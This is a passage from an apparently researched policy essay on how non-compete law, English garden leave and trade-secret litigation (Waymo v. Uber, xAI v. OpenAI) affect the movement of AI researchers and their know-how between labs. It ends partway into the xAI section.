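For a few months in 2024, most of the United States looked set to follow California. In April, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that would have banned the great majority of employee non-competes nationwide. A federal court in Texas struck it down in August, before it took effect, finding that the agency had no authority to issue it. After a change of administration, the FTC voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop its appeals and accept the judgment, according to Foley's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule*.

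The Texas court set the rule aside nationwide, so the FTC can't enforce it against any employer, as Paul, Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement* explains. The agency can still challenge particular non-competes as unfair competition. In September 2025 it brought a case against a large pet cremation company that had imposed them on nearly all its staff.

A researcher's freedom to move therefore depends mainly on state law. North Dakota and Oklahoma have banned non-competes since the nineteenth century, Minnesota banned them in 2023, and Washington State, where Microsoft is based, has since passed its own ban. Eleven states ban them only for people below a certain level of pay or seniority, which is little help to a senior AI researcher. California's ban never depended on the FTC's rule, so the rule's defeat changed nothing for labs there.

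### Effects on companies and workers

The best-known argument for the ban's economic value comes from Ronald Gilson, a law professor. In 1999 he compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had once been a serious competitor. Unlike California's courts, those in Massachusetts enforced non-competes. Gilson argued that engineers in California could therefore take what they had learned from one company to the next, and that new companies grew out of this exchange. His explanation is plausible, but the two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the law contributed.

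Michigan offers a better test because its law changed in 1985, when the legislature repealed an old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming the state's competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to track inventors' job changes in Michigan before and after the repeal, and compared them with job changes in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, and the effect was stronger for those who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do. The method misses people who don't patent and doesn't measure what knowledge moved with the inventors.

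An experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, which Andrews and colleagues describe, addresses that question more directly. The researchers randomly varied whether about 14,000 job offers to short-term finance contractors contained a non-compete, how prominent it was, and how long it lasted. The clause cut later work for competing firms by 57%, although many contractors never read it. Removing the clause did not lead contractors to disclose more sensitive information.

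That result suggests that a confidentiality agreement may protect secrets about as well as a non-compete does. It doesn't show the same for tacit knowledge, because a person who uses her own judgement at a competitor discloses nothing. For a government that wants to keep skill from reaching a rival, the 57% is more relevant. But short-term contractors in finance are very different from researchers with million-dollar offers, and a rival that wants someone badly enough may wait until her non-compete expires.

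The OECD chapter also estimates how non-competes relate to productivity across whole economies, by combining a survey of 6,112 firms in 15 countries with company accounts. When the share of workers with non-competes in an industry is 10 percentage points higher, aggregate labour productivity is about 1.9% lower. Most of the gap comes from firms behind the leaders catching up more slowly, and the rest from workers moving less readily to more productive firms. These are associations, and other features of industries that use many non-competes might explain part of them.

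The OECD's analysis treats slower catching up as a harm because economists want good methods to spread. A government that holds an ownership veto over an AI lab may want to keep the lab's methods from spreading. For that government, the same estimate is modest evidence that non-competes work. However, the estimate covers ordinary firms and excludes the most productive 5% in each industry, which would presumably include a leading AI lab.

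Some evidence also supports the employers' case for non-competes. A company may be reluctant to train people or show them its best ideas if they can take what they learn to a competitor. Several of the studies that Andrews and colleagues review find more training where non-competes are common. Others find faster wage growth among highly educated workers who sign them, which would make sense if employers invest more in these workers. Some of the extra training may instead happen because companies that can't hire experienced people have to train beginners.

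In the OECD's survey, firms that had introduced new products or trained many of their staff used non-competes about as much as other firms. Shi weighed the investment that non-competes encourage against the mobility they prevent, and found that rules close to a full ban were best for society. California's AI companies have also spent enormous sums on research while their staff were free to leave for a competitor, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the employers' argument.

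### Leaving on grounds of conscience

None of these studies counts a benefit that matters particularly in AI. A researcher who thinks her employer is being reckless can resign and continue her work somewhere she considers more careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with it about safety. If California had enforced non-competes, OpenAI might have been able to stop them from starting a competing lab for a year or more.

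A non-compete wouldn't have stopped the researchers who left OpenAI from criticising it, or from moving to a university or government agency that didn't compete with it. But a researcher who wants to show that powerful models can be built more safely needs a lab with a great deal of computing power, and most such labs are competitors. The freedom to leave also gives researchers who stay more influence. If several senior researchers object to a release and could all be working for a rival next week, management has a strong reason to listen to them.

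The same freedom let another company join the race to build more capable models. Someone who thinks competition between labs is the main danger could reasonably count Anthropic's founding as a harm of mobility, however sincere its founders were. The founders took a great deal of OpenAI's know-how with them, and a government trying to contain that know-how would have had the same reason to stop them as to stop anyone else.

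A law could restrict most moves but exempt people who leave over safety. The exemption would be hard to apply, because any researcher with a better offer could say she had safety concerns, and a court would have to decide whether she meant it.

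## Garden leave and non-competes at Google DeepMind in London

English courts will enforce a restraint on someone's work if it is reasonable, a test that California dropped in 1872. Google can therefore keep a researcher in London from joining a rival lab for a time, which it can't do to a researcher in California. Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, is headquartered in London, and former employees say it has kept some people out of the industry for up to a year.

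### What an English employer may protect

Under English law, a contract term that restrains a person's trade is void unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than it needs to. The law firm Ward Hadaway's summary, *Restrictive covenants and reform*, says the restriction has to be reasonable in scope, length and geographical area. Courts are likely to uphold a non-compete of more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

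An employer has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information and customer relationships, though few AI researchers deal with customers. Keeping a talented person away from a competitor is not a legitimate interest in itself.

*Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) is the leading case on which information an employer can protect. Fowler, the sales manager of a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans, left to set up a competing business in the same area, and several of Faccenda's staff joined him. They knew who the customers were, the best routes, what each customer usually bought and what it paid. None of them had signed a restriction on what they could do after leaving, and the Court of Appeal let them use all of this information.

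The court held that an employee has a wider duty of confidence during her employment than after it. Once she leaves, the implied duty covers only trade secrets and information confidential enough to be treated as such. Everything else she has learned becomes part of her own skill and knowledge, and she may use it for anyone. To decide whether something is a trade secret, a court considers factors such as whether the employer stressed its secrecy and whether it can easily be separated from information the employee is free to use.

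English courts can let an employer keep her out of a whole job, even if her skill is her own, because a promise of confidentiality can be hard to police. In *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977), an executive at a mail-order company was leaving for its main rival, and the Court of Appeal held him to a 12-month restriction. Nobody could easily say which of the things he remembered were confidential, or catch him using them. The American court in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* reasoned in much the same way, although Redmond, unlike Harris, had not agreed to such a restriction in his contract.

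A non-compete justified by the need to protect secrets also keeps the employee's skill from a rival while it lasts. This by-product is useful to a government worried about tacit knowledge, but a lab could not use it to justify the restriction. It could not defend a three-year non-compete by arguing that a researcher's judgement will still be valuable in three years, because that judgement belongs to the researcher.

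### Before and after the contract ends

Garden leave happens during the employment contract, and a non-compete begins when the contract ends. An employer can use one after the other.

*Evening Standard v Henderson* (1987) shows how garden leave works when an employee objects. Henderson, the newspaper's production manager, owed a year's notice but gave two months because he wanted to join a new rival paper. The court could not make him work for the Evening Standard, but it ordered him not to work for the rival during his notice period, on condition that the Evening Standard kept paying him.

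An employer should have a contract clause that allows it to put staff on garden leave. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), a bookmaker without such a clause tried to keep a senior dealer in spread betting at home for his notice period. The Court of Appeal refused to allow this, partly because his skills needed practice and he had a right to exercise them. An AI researcher could make the same argument. Even with a clause, a court won't usually enforce garden leave for longer than the employer needs.

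During a non-compete the researcher has no job and, in England, usually no pay from her old employer. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay compensation for this period. Ward Hadaway notes that time on garden leave counts towards the restriction. A researcher who spends six months' notice on garden leave and has a 12-month restriction would then be unable to join a competitor for 12 months in total, with pay for the first six.

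Until 2019, one overly broad word could void an entire non-compete. Mary-Caroline Tillman worked in London for the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, and her contract barred her for six months from being "engaged", "concerned" or "interested" in a competing business. When she left in January 2017 to join a competitor, she argued that "interested" would stop her from owning even one share in a competitor, which made the clause wider than the firm needed and therefore entirely void.

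In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court agreed with Tillman about the word "interested", but it cut out only "or interested" and left the rest of the clause in force. A court may delete words if what remains makes sense without additions and the deletion doesn't greatly change the overall effect of the restrictions. It can't rewrite the clause. If a lab imposes a 24-month non-compete and a court thinks 12 months would have been reasonable, the court can't change the number, and the lab may have no enforceable non-compete.

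That judgment came nearly two years after the six months had ended. In practice, Tillman was held back by a High Court order in late May 2017, which kept her from starting her new job until the Court of Appeal lifted it on 21 July, days before the restriction would have expired. Most non-compete disputes are likewise settled in effect by whether the employer gets such an order before the restriction expires. The loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so a researcher may prefer to wait out a restriction even if she would probably win in court.

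### What is known about DeepMind's contracts

Most of the public information about DeepMind's restrictions comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to *Business Insider* in April 2025. They described restrictions of six months for staff working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and up to a year for some senior researchers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes the full year as paid garden leave. The accounts don't always distinguish garden leave from non-competes, so it is unclear how much of this time DeepMind pays for.

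Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", wording that closely follows the legal test.

Former staff objected mainly to the length. One told *Business Insider* that a year is "forever in AI" and that no employer wants to sign someone who can't start for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who by then led AI work at Microsoft, wrote on X that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" about notice periods and non-competes. He called the practice an abuse of power and told them not to sign. He was in a position to hire them, and said they were asking him for jobs, so he was hardly neutral, but he seems to have had first-hand knowledge that the clauses were holding people back.

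Some researchers in London were considering moving to California to get round the restrictions, according to TechRepublic. This might work for someone who transfers to Google's Californian offices, stays for a while and then resigns. It is riskier for someone who moves during her notice period, because an English court could still order her not to start the new job, even if a Californian court would not help enforce the order.

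More recent reports confirm that the restrictions are still a grievance but give little detail about how long they last. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a dispute that November over a different term, a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. DeepMind staff said the ban could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. The six-month and 12-month figures therefore still rest on the anonymous accounts from 2025, and DeepMind may have changed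 its contracts since.

### What a delay is worth

The faster a researcher's knowledge goes out of date, the more a rival loses by waiting for her. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that took 1,000 chips in January would take 500 in September. The plausible range is wide, from five to 14 months.

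Their data end in 2023, and AI systems now do a good deal of the labs' research, so progress may well be faster today. The table therefore also shows results for an assumed halving time of four months. The figures are for a hypothetical researcher who leaves knowing the best methods in the world and learns nothing new while she is away. Each figure is the computing power that the best methods need when she starts her new job, as a share of what her methods need.

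| Time away | If methods halve the cost every 8 months | If they halve it every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 59% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% |
| 12 months | 35% | 13% |

At the published rate of progress, her methods are still fairly close to the best after three months, but after a year they need nearly three times as much computing power as the newest ones.

However, her new employer will compare her methods with its own, which may be well behind the world's best. Suppose her old lab is nine months ahead of the rival, and both improve at the published rate. If she could start on the day she resigned, she would cut the computing power the rival needs for a given result to 46% of what it was. If she had to wait three months, the rival would have closed a third of the gap to her methods by itself, and she could cut its needs only to 59%. After six months, she could cut them only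 to 77%. After a year, the rival would have passed the methods she knew when she left, and they would no longer help it.

So on these assumptions, leave has to last as long as the lead to use it up, whatever the halving time. There is some evidence on how long leads last. Several labs matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and Buck Shlegeris guessed that seeing inside a frontier company would be worth about 2.5 months of foresight. If those are typical, three months of leave removes much of the value of a researcher's recipes to another leading lab, and six months removes most of it. A year seems excessive for a move between two leading labs, though it might not be for a move to a company that is a year behind.

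The calculation treats progress as a smooth average, but individual secrets don't lose their value that evenly. A rival might never discover a particular trick independently, and the trick would then stay valuable for as long as the researcher's old lab keeps it secret and nobody finds something better. Such a secret would be the lab's best argument for a long restriction. In most cases, though, fast progress weakens the lab's legal position. If the secrets a researcher remembers are nearly worthless after six months, the lab will struggle to convince a judge that it needs a 12-month restriction.

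Judgement and skill fade more slowly because they aren't tied to a particular model. A learning-rate schedule that worked for last year's training run may be useless on new chips with a different architecture, but someone who knows how to find a good schedule can do it again on the new system. She also knows which small experiments tend to mislead, and how to tell a promising result from a lucky one. Nuclear weapons designers needed five years to become useful, and it would be surprising if an ability that took years to acquire disappeared after a year of garden leave.

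Tacit knowledge does become dated. A researcher who comes back after a year has to learn new tools and catch up on results that her new colleagues already know, which might take her a few months. AI agents may also now do some of the work she was good at.

Garden leave therefore delays a rival's access to both a departing researcher's recipes and her skill. The recipes may have little value by the time the rival gets them, but her skill keeps most of its value, and the rival has to do without her work in the meantime. Delaying her skill could be useful to a government that wants a lab to stay ahead through a particular year, but no lawful period of leave is long enough for a government that wants to keep it from the rival permanently.

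### Where DeepMind's leavers went

According to data from the firm Zeki, reported by Nolan, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined a direct competitor. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

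The figures can't show that garden leave has failed. They cover DeepMind worldwide and aren't split by country or contract, and many of its staff work in California, where non-competes are void. Garden leave is also meant to delay a move, and the figures record where people went but not how long they waited before starting.

Zeki works from public information, so someone on garden leave may still appear to work at DeepMind. The figures also can't include people who turned down a rival's offer because of their contract, even though the restriction affected them most.

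A second set of figures has similar problems. In *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, Chandler (2026) reported that 112 former DeepMind employees had launched start-ups since the second quarter of 2025, 70 of them based in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom. British contracts may have discouraged some founders, but American investors also have far more money, and the count doesn't show which office each founder had left. Some people do start companies in London, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which was valued at $5.1 billion by August 2026.

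A better test would compare people in similar jobs at DeepMind's London and Californian offices. It would measure the time between each person's last day of real work and first day at a competitor, and count how many people received outside offers but stayed. Google has some of this data, and the rival labs have the rest.

Restrictions may also put people off joining, which wouldn't show up in departures. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. The current and former staff Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on competitors' pay and shares, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race, so contracts are at most one cause among several.

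### Plans to change the law

British governments have been considering limits on non-competes for several years. In May 2023 the Conservative government said it would cap them at three months, and then did nothing. The Labour government reopened the question in November 2025 with the working paper from the Department for Business and Trade. It estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain had a non-compete, typically of around six months, and asked for views on these options:

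- a cap on length, perhaps three months
- a cap that depends on the size of the company, for instance three months for employers with more than 250 staff and six months for smaller ones
- a complete ban
- a ban for people who earn less than a certain salary
- a ban below that salary combined with a three-month cap above it

A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would hardly affect AI labs. The paper's example of a high threshold is £125,140, and the researchers labs compete for earn much more. The department said the combined option would reach higher-paid sectors, naming tech and AI.

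The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, supported the combined option in February 2026. In its response, which has the same title as the department's paper, *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, it called non-competes "a broad and often blunt form of restriction". It did not recommend a complete ban, because the case for non-competes is stronger in some highly paid jobs, where employees have more bargaining power and can better afford time without a salary. It also listed confidentiality agreements and garden leave among the more targeted ways for employers to protect themselves.

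On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. He said some companies had gone too far and were holding back innovation. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), published the same day, pointed out that the announcement didn't say whether the clauses would be banned or capped. Financial and consulting lobby groups asked the government to reform the clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The autumn Budget did little to clarify the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

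If the government capped non-competes at three months, a DeepMind researcher with a six-month non-compete could join a rival three months sooner. At the published rate of progress, the best methods when she started there would need 77% as much computing power as the methods she knew, instead of 59%. The cap might not affect a senior researcher whose 12 months consisted entirely of garden leave, because it wouldn't limit notice periods.

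The obvious response for labs would therefore be to lengthen notice periods and keep people at home for longer. In *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, Freshfields expects employers to consider this, along with making shares and bonuses depend on compliance with other restrictions. If 40 researchers on £600,000 a year left a lab annually, nine more months of garden leave for each would cost £18 million in salaries. A frontier lab could easily afford that, but a start-up with two years of funding could not. Long notice periods usually bind the employer too, so the lab might also have to pay the extra nine months' salary to anyone it dismissed.

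This would be better for the researcher than an unpaid non-compete, but a rival would wait just as long to hire her. That may be why the government has begun to look at notice periods as well. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that Burnham's promised legislation would cover lengthy notice periods, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the same. If Parliament limited both non-competes and notice periods, a London lab could delay a departing researcher by a few months at most.

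A British government with a special share in a lab might want the lab to keep its senior researchers on long garden leave, and could require its own consent before the lab released anyone early. But it would also be shortening that leave by law so that start-ups could hire the same people. It could exempt labs in which it holds a special share, but those are the labs that the founders who signed the open letter in September want to hire from. Without an exemption, the consent right would cover only the months of leave the new law still allowed.

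## Waymo v. Uber

When a researcher in California leaves for a rival, her old lab can't hold her on garden leave, so its main legal option is to sue over trade secrets. Waymo, a self-driving car company that began as a project inside Google, brought the best-known suit of this kind against Uber in 2017, after a leading Waymo engineer left and ended up running Uber's competing programme. Waymo had far better evidence of copying than most employers have, so the case shows roughly the most that such a suit can achieve.

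Uber bought Otto, a start-up that the engineer had formed twelve days before he resigned from Google. Google sold nothing to Uber, so a special share in Google would not have helped.

### The downloads and the purchase of Otto

Anthony Levandowski led Google's work on lidar, the laser sensors that let a self-driving car measure its surroundings. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying the lidar team. William Alsup, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard the case, described what happened next in a May 2017 order (Alsup, 2017, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*).

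On 11 December 2015 Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files from a password-protected server to his work laptop. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January 2016 he exported six more documents to a personal device and told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company. He formed that company, Ottomotto, on 15 January and resigned without notice on 27 January.

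Uber was involved before Levandowski left Waymo. In mid-January its executives drew up a list of milestones for "NewCo" for him to review. By March Uber had a forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, examining his files and devices, and in April Uber and Levandowski signed an agreement to defend themselves jointly if Waymo sued. Two more Waymo employees joined him at Otto in late July. In August Uber bought Otto for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

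Google discovered the downloads only around October 2016, when it investigated the departures. In December a circuit-board supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee drawings of a board made for Uber, and Waymo thought the design closely resembled its own. This was Waymo's first evidence that Uber might be using the files. Waymo sued Uber on 23 February 2017, more than 14 months after the downloads.

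Waymo left Levandowski out of the suit because his employment contract would have sent the dispute to private arbitration. He refused to answer most of Waymo's questions, relying on his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The risk of prosecution therefore made the civil case harder to prove, though it may also discourage theft.

### The injunction of May 2017

A preliminary injunction is a court order that applies until the trial. A company that wants one must normally show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that the order would be fair to both sides, and that it would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California will also accept "serious questions" about who should win, if refusing the order would hurt the company much more than granting it would hurt its opponent.

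Waymo met this easier standard. Alsup thought misuse of the files might be "virtually untraceable", because Levandowski could read them at home and Uber could attribute any breakthrough to his talent. Alsup quoted a remark from earlier in the case: "this is not someone who has to steal anything. He knows this stuff."

His order of 11 May 2017 required Uber to:

- use all its authority over its staff to stop them using the downloaded files and to get the files returned by 31 May, whether or not they contained secrets
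- remove Levandowski from any lidar role and keep him from discussing lidar with Uber's staff, suppliers or customers
- give a sworn account of everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files, and a log of every conversation at Uber in which he had mentioned lidar
- let Waymo's lawyers and an expert inspect its lidar work, and let a court-appointed monitor visit its offices

Uber could keep developing lidar. It could even keep using two design features that Alsup suspected had come from Waymo, because he thought a ban would hurt Uber too much given how little Waymo had shown so far. The order barred Levandowski from lidar work but let him stay at Uber and work on other parts of the car. Uber had moved him off lidar shortly before the ruling, so this restriction changed little for Uber. The other former Waymo engineers could keep working on lidar as long as they didn't use the files.

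Uber fired Levandowski later in 2017, according to the finance publication CFO. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018) that Uber had mostly complied with the injunction. But Uber couldn't order Stroz Friedberg to hand over the material it had collected from Levandowski, because he had a separate agreement with the firm. Even the files were hard to recover, though files are the easiest kind of know-how for a court to retrieve.

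### Limits on orders about a person's job

Waymo sued under both California's trade secret law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The federal act lets a court forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, in the same words as the model act on which most states base their own laws. IPWatchdog points out that Congress added limits the model act lacks. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, an injunction may not prevent a person from taking a job. A court may put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence that she threatens to misappropriate a secret. What she knows is not enough by itself. An injunction also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work.

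The federal act therefore leaves little or no room for inevitable disclosure. The rule about state law also stops a company from using a federal claim to get round California's ban on non-competes. But the act does not displace the states' own trade secret laws, and a company can sue under both at once, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains. The limits apply only to the federal claim, so in a state whose courts accept inevitable disclosure, a lab could still ask for an order under state law to keep a researcher from taking a job at a rival.

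The injunction against Uber fits within these limits. Levandowski kept his job, and the court restricted his work because of evidence that he had taken 14,000 files.

The same kind of order might also work badly at an AI lab. Lidar is one component of a self-driving car, so an engineer barred from working on it can still do other useful work. If a court barred the leader of a lab's training runs from working on training, she would have little left to do, and a judge might decide that the order effectively kept her from taking the job.

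### From 121 secrets to eight

Waymo first listed 121 trade secrets. Judge Alsup complained that the company kept claiming broad groups of solutions to common engineering problems, when at most it owned the particular solution it had chosen.

The first item on the list, for example, concerned the spacing of lasers on a circuit board. Each laser's position behind the lens determines where its beam lands. If the lasers are evenly spaced, their beams land further apart on more distant ground, so the sensor may miss things there. Alsup held that Waymo's solution followed from well-known physics and was "nothing more than Optics 101". He wrote that general engineering principles are part of the "intellectual equipment" of technical employees and that no company can own them.

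However, he accepted that a specific design could be a secret if Waymo had reached it through months of trial and error, even if the general idea was well known. By the same reasoning, an AI lab could protect the exact learning-rate schedule it arrived at after hundreds of experiments, but not the idea of lowering the learning rate during training, which every competent researcher knows.

Waymo had cut its list of 121 technical secrets to nine by the autumn. Courthouse News reported that it did so after Alsup ruled that some of them were public knowledge. Some of the 112 it dropped may still have had value, since any jury would have needed a shorter list.

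One of the nine, number 96, covered the whole design of a circuit board with hundreds of components. California law requires a company to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can search its opponent's records, so that it can't search them first and then claim whatever it finds. Waymo eventually said that Uber had copied one small feature of the board. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out number 96 in an order of 30 October 2017. The feature was largely the "Optics 101" idea again, and Uber's board was different.

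Uber also argued that number 9, which concerned the use of a lens in front of each laser, was ordinary knowledge for any lidar engineer. Alsup left that question for the jury. According to the same order, a Waymo engineer had told the company's lawyers that the downloaded files were "low-value" and that engineers regularly downloaded the entire collection. Waymo disclosed this only when the court forced it to.

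Waymo also had to prove that Uber had used the remaining eight secrets. At a hearing in October 2017 Alsup said he was sceptical that it could, according to Fortune's *Judge Voices Skepticism About Waymo's Trade Secrets Case Against Uber* (2017). He postponed the trial twice because evidence arrived late, including about 15,000 emails from Levandowski's time at Otto and a former Uber employee's allegations that the company had destroyed evidence. Nearly a year after Waymo sued, it still had no finding that Uber had used any particular secret.

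### The engineers' skill and the time gained

Before Uber bought Otto, an Uber executive estimated that the purchase could speed up the company's self-driving programme by one to two years. She put the extra profit at $836 million to $2.61 billion, depending on the time saved and the number of cities Uber would serve. Waymo's damages expert used her figures to value individual trade secrets. His total was $1.86 billion, according to *Waymo Can't Use $1.86B Damages Report In Uber Trial* (Atkins, 2017).

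Alsup refused to let him testify. In its order of 2 November 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the estimate covered everything Uber would get from Otto, much of which Uber was free to buy. That included a team of engineers with rare knowledge, skill and experience, and the chance to slow down competitors by taking their staff. Waymo's own expert had conceded that Uber's gains from recruiting Google's engineers had nothing to do with misappropriation.

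This may be the most important ruling in the case for a government worried about tacit knowledge. Uber expected to gain a year or more, and the law treated whatever part of that gain came from the engineers' skill as legitimate. Even if Waymo had won on all eight secrets, Uber could have kept the engineers who did not break the law, along with all their skills.

The injunction also came late. By May 2017, Levandowski had spent more than eight months at Uber, after about six months at Otto. Alsup doubted that a court could fully restore the two companies' positions after a trial. Even if a court orders a company to remove a design, its engineers keep what they learned from building it.

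The one-to-two-year estimate was a forecast, and Uber may have gained much less. Hiring Waymo's engineers did not give Uber a lasting lead. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020 and now works with Waymo as a partner (Fortune, 2025).

### The settlement

The trial began on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled on 9 February, its fifth day. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $244.8 million at a $72 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Stunner* (2018). It paid no cash. Uber also agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software, although the trial was only about hardware, as Fortune (2018) noted. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Travis Kalanick as Uber's chief executive, expressed regret but did not admit that Uber had used any of Waymo's trade secrets. He wrote in *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018) that he did not believe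 any had reached the company.

The payment was small compared with most of the other sums in the case. It was a little over a third of what Uber paid for Otto, and less than 30% of the lowest estimate of Uber's extra profit. Waymo had originally wanted $1 billion, and Uber had rejected a proposal for $500 million in shares earlier that week, according to ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo*. Robohub's 2018 article on the settlement was titled *Uber and Waymo settle lawsuit in a giant victory for Uber*. A Fortune columnist thought Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, had probably settled because it had doubts about its case.

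The settlement looks less generous to Uber when compared with another of its internal figures. Before the purchase, Uber estimated that each month of development it saved would be worth $20 million. By that estimate, it gave up about a year's worth of savings in the settlement, in addition to going through a year of legal costs and embarrassing testimony.

The settlement also led to a review of Uber's software that the trial might not have produced. The companies jointly hired an independent expert, and in November 2019 Uber disclosed that the expert had made findings against certain functions in the software. 9to5Google (2019) reported that Uber might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence. Waymo said the findings confirmed that Uber had misappropriated its software, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. With access to the code, the expert had found a problem in an area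 that the eight secrets did not cover, but the disclosure came almost four years after Levandowski left Google.

### Prosecution and pardon

Alsup took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation while the civil case was ongoing, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In August 2019 a federal grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. The US attorney said that "all of us have the right to change jobs" but that nobody has the right to take things on the way out (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2019).

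Levandowski made a deal with prosecutors in the spring of 2020 and pleaded guilty to one count. He admitted taking an internal document that tracked the project's weekly progress, intending to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

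The court delayed the start of the sentence because of the pandemic, and Levandowski never served it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) announced a full pardon from President Trump on 20 January 2021. The investor Peter Thiel was among Levandowski's supporters, and the White House quoted Alsup's description of him as a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer". Despite the pardon, he still owed Waymo the restitution and Google another $179 million, according to Input.

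### Whether the case deterred others

Rosenblatt (2020) reported in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* that prosecutors had asked for prison partly as a deterrent. There is good reason to think the case did deter others. A celebrated engineer lost his job, became a convicted criminal and owed more money than almost anyone could pay. Uber spent $680 million on his company and then had to let Waymo's lawyers inspect its work. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) saw the prosecution as evidence that the Justice Department had become more active against trade secret theft, but warned companies that they still had to protect themselves.

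The penalties may instead have been too small and uncertain to deter anyone. Uber settled for a fraction of what it had hoped to gain, and Levandowski got a pardon before he spent any time in prison. Engineers have also continued to take files. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* describes a man who stole secrets from the chipmaker Broadcom before leaving, then consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty in May 2022. A few such cases are weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody can count the engineers who thought about copying files and decided not to.

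The case probably made companies more careful about how they hire. One of the two Waymo employees who followed Levandowski to Otto, a manager who had dealt with lidar suppliers, had signed offer letters promising not to bring or use another company's confidential information. He swore that he had kept no files, and the injunction did not remove him from his role. Uber could not produce such a letter for Levandowski, and Alsup counted this against the company. A rival lab can easily avoid Uber's mistake by having each new researcher sign a similar promise and leave her old laptop behind. The lab still gets her skill, and her former employer has much less evidence to take to court.

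## xAI and Apple against OpenAI: lawsuits over hiring between AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI in September 2025 with a weaker case than Waymo had against Uber. Waymo could show that the engineer who downloaded its files went on to run Uber's self-driving programme. xAI accused two departing engineers of copying its source code, but one of them never worked at OpenAI, and xAI had no evidence that anyone there had used the code. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit twice. Her rulings set out the limited responsibility an AI lab has when it hires a rival's staff.

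### Eight departures in one summer

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all joined OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI called this a "hiring spree" meant to obtain its secrets, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported.

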